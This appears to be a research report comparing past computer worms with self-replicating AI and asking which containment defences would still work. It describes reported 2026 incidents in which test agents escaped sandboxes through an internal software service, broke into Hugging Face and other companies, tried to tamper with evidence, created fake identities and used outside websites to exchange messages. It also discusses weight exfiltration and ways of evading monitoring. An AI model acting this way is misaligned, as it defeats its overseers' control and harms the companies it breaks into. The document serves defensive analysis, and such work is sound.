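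To escape, one of the most capable models would have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre and then find hardware that can run them, an obstacle that a human attacker doesn't face. Claude Mythos broke out of a closed test environment and reached the Internet in Anthropic's tests, according to Futurism, but this did not involve copying any weights. Anyone can already download open-weight models, so their weights don't have to be taken out of a data centre. However, these models have been less capable than the best closed ones, and the smallest one to succeed in Palisade's test still ran on a data-centre processor.

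AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked risks to a category for further research, so it no longer affects whether the company may release a model.

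## Which defences against worms would hold against AI that copies itself

Five conditions helped people contain worms. Each worm had a fixed set of exploits, and its code had features that defenders could learn to recognise. Many botnets depended on a command channel that defenders could seize. Each program had a human author whom the police might find, and it did not respond to the defenders' actions. Self-copying AI could be an AI worm that somebody releases on purpose or a rogue AI that nobody controls, and some of these conditions would hold for only one of them.

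Nobody was actively defending the systems in the laboratory experiments, so they are weak evidence of how such a program would fare against defenders. Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents got out of companies' tests, are better evidence.

### The test agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the Internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for material that would help with their test tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks* reports that about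 700 agents took part, a figure from an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* describes an agent that created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

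These were not outbreaks of self-copying AI. OpenAI ran the models on its own computers, so it could have stopped every agent by ending the tests.

### A fixed set of exploits

Patching a single flaw protected a machine from Code Red. Guan and colleagues point out that against an AI worm, a patch closes one way in but leaves any others open. Suppose that a machine can have any of *m* weaknesses, and that owners have fixed each weakness on a share *q* of machines. If the fixes are independent, the share of machines with at least one weakness left is

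1 − *q*^*m*

If *q* is 90 percent, a worm that can use only one weakness can enter 10 percent of machines, one that can use any of five can enter 41 percent, and one that can use any of ten can enter 65 percent. The real increase would be smaller because automatic updates usually install many patches together, but these updates don't correct weak passwords or careless settings.

This condition is therefore much weaker with AI, but it still applies, because the program needs at least one weakness on each machine. A small model may not find one on a well-maintained computer, but OpenAI's much stronger model found flaws that nobody had reported.

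Guan and colleagues recommend defences that work whatever exploit the attacker uses. A zero-trust network checks identity and permission for every access request, even those from inside the network. Segmentation divides a network into small parts, so a captured machine can reach only a few others. The Toronto test network had neither defence, and every machine could reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case. They did not test how much either measure would have slowed the worm, but NotPetya's spread through Maersk from a single computer suggests segmentation can matter a great deal.

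Rohlf, who in 2024 considered self-copying AI very unlikely in the short to medium term, gives much the same advice. He treats such AI as a continuation of a familiar malware problem and thinks simple isolation helps against both human and AI attackers. He expected AI agents to have trouble breaking into remote computers, which they can't study closely, and worried more about agents escaping from their own test environments, which they can examine from the inside. In the incident at OpenAI, agents did escape from their test environment, but they went on to break into another company's systems, which counts against his expectation about remote computers.

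The incident also shows how easily isolation can be incomplete. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the Internet but let them use an internal service for installing software, and they got out through that service.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses invented figures to illustrate what isolation could achieve. It models two groups of AI agents that pass harmful instructions to one another. Neither group could sustain an outbreak by itself, but because they also infect each other, 100 infected agents lead to about 109 in the next generation. With controls that isolate the agents and stop instructions from persisting in their memory, 100 lead to only 38. After five generations, the outbreak has grown to 155 agents per generation without the controls and fallen below one with them. In this example, controls needn't be perfect to end an outbreak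 that is only just sustaining itself.

### Recognisable code

An AI worm can write a different attack for each machine, and Air and colleagues found that the copies in their study also set up their software differently each time. Scanning for byte patterns would therefore catch less than it did with Slammer.

If the AI copies its weights, however, every copy includes the same very large file. Recognising a popular open-weight model would help little, because many companies run the same file legitimately. The weights of a closed model should not exist outside its developer's control, so in principle a match found elsewhere would almost never be a false positive. But somebody would have to run the scans, and even a slight change to the weights would defeat an exact match.

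Looking for suspicious behaviour would probably work better. The Toronto worm reused stolen passwords and contacted other copies in regular ways that network monitoring could have detected. Guan and colleagues warn that this was partly because they chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, and that a later one might imitate ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's agents were not told to hide, but Satter and Seetharaman report that many tried to. One in five agents that the independent investigators examined expressed a clear interest in manipulating evidence. OpenAI said its agents' tampering had not affected the records its automated systems reviewed. Defenders would be safer keeping their records on machines that the AI can't reach, as the Toronto researchers did when they checked each infection from outside.

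Rohlf suggests building features into models that would let other computers identify the models or limit what they can do. He concedes that criminals could remove such features or never include them. The features might still help with a model that escaped from a careful developer.

### A command channel to seize

How well a takedown works depends on where the model runs. If a worm relies on a commercial model, the provider can close the account it uses, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run an open-weight model on captured machines, so no company could cut it off and it had no central point to take down. Conficker also kept spreading after defenders cut off its author, but it could do nothing new without orders, whereas an AI worm could keep devising new attacks on its own.

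Even so, copies may have reasons to communicate. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages by leaving notes in the internal software service. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that, in an episode that began in May, agents also turned an outside website into a bulletin board. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* mentions ten further sites where agents used the comment sections without hacking anything.

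Defenders can't seize every website that accepts comments, and an AI that loses one message board can apparently find another. They may therefore learn more by reading the AI's messages than by blocking them.

### An author to deter

When somebody releases an AI worm on purpose, the police can look for that person as they would for any other worm. With a rogue AI, the law can act only on the company that built or ran it.

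The European Union may soon test how well that works. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents, and that these could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests.

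The threat of a fine could make developers more careful, which matters because they have the best chance of preventing an escape. Once the AI is running on other people's computers, punishing the developer does not stop the copies.

### No response to the defenders' moves

A worm adapted to a defence only when its author changed it, and this took time. Conficker's author needed about three weeks to release a new version in response to the working group.

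At OpenAI it took about two days. The company's report gives this sequence for 2026:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 and 6 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI closed the route they had been using.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed.
- From 8 July agents used a different flaw to reach the Internet.
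- Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, and on 20 July it began to contain the agents.

Agents in new test runs may have looked for any way out and found the one that was left, rather than reacting to the defence. OpenAI also notes that some of the agents had trained while the earlier openings existed, so they may have learned to look for such openings. Either way, closing one route gained the defenders about two days, and they needed eleven more to notice the next one.

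Of the five conditions, AI undermines this one most clearly. The improvised fixes of 1988 worked only because no copy of the Morris worm could try anything else. Defences that leave the program no alternative, such as ending a test or switching off the computer the model runs on, would still work. OpenAI could have done this on 27 June, but nobody there realised how serious the activity was.

Researchers quoted in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar escapes as agents become more capable. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Other escapes came to light within weeks, so the evidence that it was a major warning shot is stronger than the evidence that it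 was the last.

### What slows AI down

Self-copying AI also has handicaps that worms never had. Its weights are far larger than any worm, and few computers can run them. Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a copy, including large file transfers, unusual processor use and new programs for running models. None of these would stand out in a data centre that works on AI.

An AI could also rent computers instead of breaking into them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Its authors disagreed about how large a population of these agents was likely to grow.

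Cost is one reason to expect a limit on the number of copies. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Running 75,000 copies would therefore cost $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, so the copies would have to earn about as much as one of the world's most successful groups of thieves. Running 700 copies would be much easier to pay for, at $6 million to $12 million a year.

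The handicaps matter much less for an AI that is still inside its developer's data centre, where its weights are already stored, the processors are suitable, and a heavy load attracts no attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments among the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

### Seven weeks instead of two minutes

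To reach Slammer's total of at least 75,000 machines, a single copy needs log₂(75,000), or about 16.2 doublings, however long each doubling lasts.

| Program | Doubling time | Time from 1 to 75,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Code Red | 26 minutes | 7 hours |
| Palisade's chain, if every attack succeeded | 54 minutes | 15 hours |
| WannaCry | 1.2 hours | 19 hours |
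| Palisade's chain, if one attack in three succeeded | 130 minutes | 35 hours |
| Toronto worm | 38 hours | 26 days |
| AI on cheap household devices (assumed rate) | 3 days | 49 days |

The calculation assumes that growth never slows and nobody removes a copy. These assumptions are especially unrealistic for Palisade's chain, which would need 75,000 vulnerable machines with data-centre processors. The three-day figure is an assumption based on Zhou and Freeman's expectation that doubling on such devices would take days. The AI figures also come from tests without defenders, so a real outbreak might well be slower.

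In 49 days, analysts could take a captured copy apart, software makers could patch the flaws it had used, and courts could issue warrants. Automatic updates could reach nearly every machine that receives them. ICANN had little more than half that time to enlist the domain registries against Conficker.

Slow growth also makes it easier for defenders to bring an outbreak below the epidemic threshold. If the number of copies doubles every three days, each copy takes an average of 3/ln 2, or 4.3, days to make another. The outbreak would shrink if defenders removed copies in less time than that, on average, whereas with Slammer they would have had only 12 seconds.

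But most organisations take longer than 4.3 days to detect an intruder. The median for companies is ten days, and if each copy survived that long, it would make about 2.3 others. The outbreak would then keep growing unless at least 57 percent of the possible targets were protected. Well-run companies could realistically reach that level, though the 99.7 percent needed against Slammer was unrealistic. It may not be achievable for television boxes and cameras, because hardly anyone monitors or repairs them.

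Much of the 49 days could also pass before anyone noticed the outbreak. After ten days, only about ten copies would exist. If defenders discovered the outbreak at 1,000 copies, 30 days would have passed and 19 would remain. An outbreak that began with 1,000 copies would skip those 30 days. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, and they expect the time to shrink as models and processors improve.

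The number of copies is also a poor measure of the danger. Each copy of Slammer could only send more copies, but about 700 of OpenAI's agents were enough to break into a major technology company in three days.

### Working out who is attacking

Responders would spend some of the time finding out who was behind the attack. RAND's crisis exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months from spring 2025, dealt mainly with this problem. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the first half of the exercise, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible.

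Their preferred response depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while seeking its close cooperation.

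The participants did find some measures that made sense no matter who was attacking. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were rogue AI agents that had spread around the world. A population of copies that doubled every three days would grow fivefold in that week. The participants wanted a response plan, secure communications, backups for essential services and a private channel to China, and said that the United States had not prepared for such an attack. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

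RAND wrote the scenario, and each run lasted only two hours, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is or how it would unfold. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker is realistic. OpenAI took a day to connect the suspicious activity on its own network with the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Rohlf expected AI to give defenders a substantial advantage and attackers only a marginal one, because defenders could use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on too many uncertain factors for a single answer and will probably change over time. They draw on earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Andrew Lohn.

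AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches. It does less to speed up installing patches, which depends on owners and company policies. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect more capable models to raise the risk of worms at first, for between two weeks and three months. Defenders might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as programs that their makers have checked with AI replace older ones. Large attacks may also push people to improve their security, as seems to have happened after the worms of the early 2000s.

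The length of the dangerous period depends on how fast people install patches. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software, 90 percent of patches may now be in place within two weeks to three months. When hackers attacked Microsoft's mail servers in 2021, owners had patched 80 percent of them after 10 days and more than 92 percent after 23, so the unpatched share halved every four to six days. Those owners probably patched faster than usual because they knew an attack was under way.

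Defenders also have an advantage as long as the best models stay under their developers' control. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. That lag is longer than the three months most patches may need, but barely long enough for new software to start replacing old.

Guan and colleagues think the debate pays too much attention to undiscovered flaws, because most real attacks use known flaws, weak passwords and careless settings. If they are right, the side that fixes or exploits known problems faster gains the most from AI. A company with a good security team can have AI check its network every day, so it may well gain as much as its attackers. The owner of an old camera gains nothing, and neither do other people an attacker can reach through it.

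### What experts expected

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the survey between July 2025 and January 2026, and 17 to 21 people answered each round. They answered questions about worms that destroy or encrypt data, first assuming that AI stopped improving. They then assumed that anyone could download an AI with no safeguards, and that it would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits, the very powerful kind that major worms need, with three months of full-time work.

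| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with the AI | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the chance without it | 3.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without the AI | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with the AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups agree more closely on how much AI would multiply the risk than on how large the risk is. The damage figures are hard to reconcile with the respondents' other answers. Their estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm imply that, without the AI, expected damage would be only about $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. Historical losses also suggest about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figures implausible.

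Extreme cases explain part of the gap. Both groups put the chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in damage at roughly 0.1 percent, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the yearly average. Halstead and Righetti's own rough upper limit for damage from a worm today is $150 billion.

The survey's sample was also very small, and the respondents had read an earlier version of the report, which may have influenced their answers. They answered before Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at writing exploits. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, but they did not consider the threshold met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

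The survey also covered a narrower danger than self-copying AI, in which a hacker uses AI to write the exploit and then releases an ordinary worm that can't reason. Signatures and patches would work against this worm as they did against WannaCry, but they might come too late if the flaw was new.

The median respondent in both groups thought restricting access to the AI would lower the risk, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies. Under one, the developer would keep the model on its own servers and train it to refuse harmful requests, which respondents thought would do more to stop less skilled attackers than skilled ones. Under the other, selected defenders would get the full model four months before everyone else. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, and some thought releasing the weights afterwards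 would undo much of the benefit.
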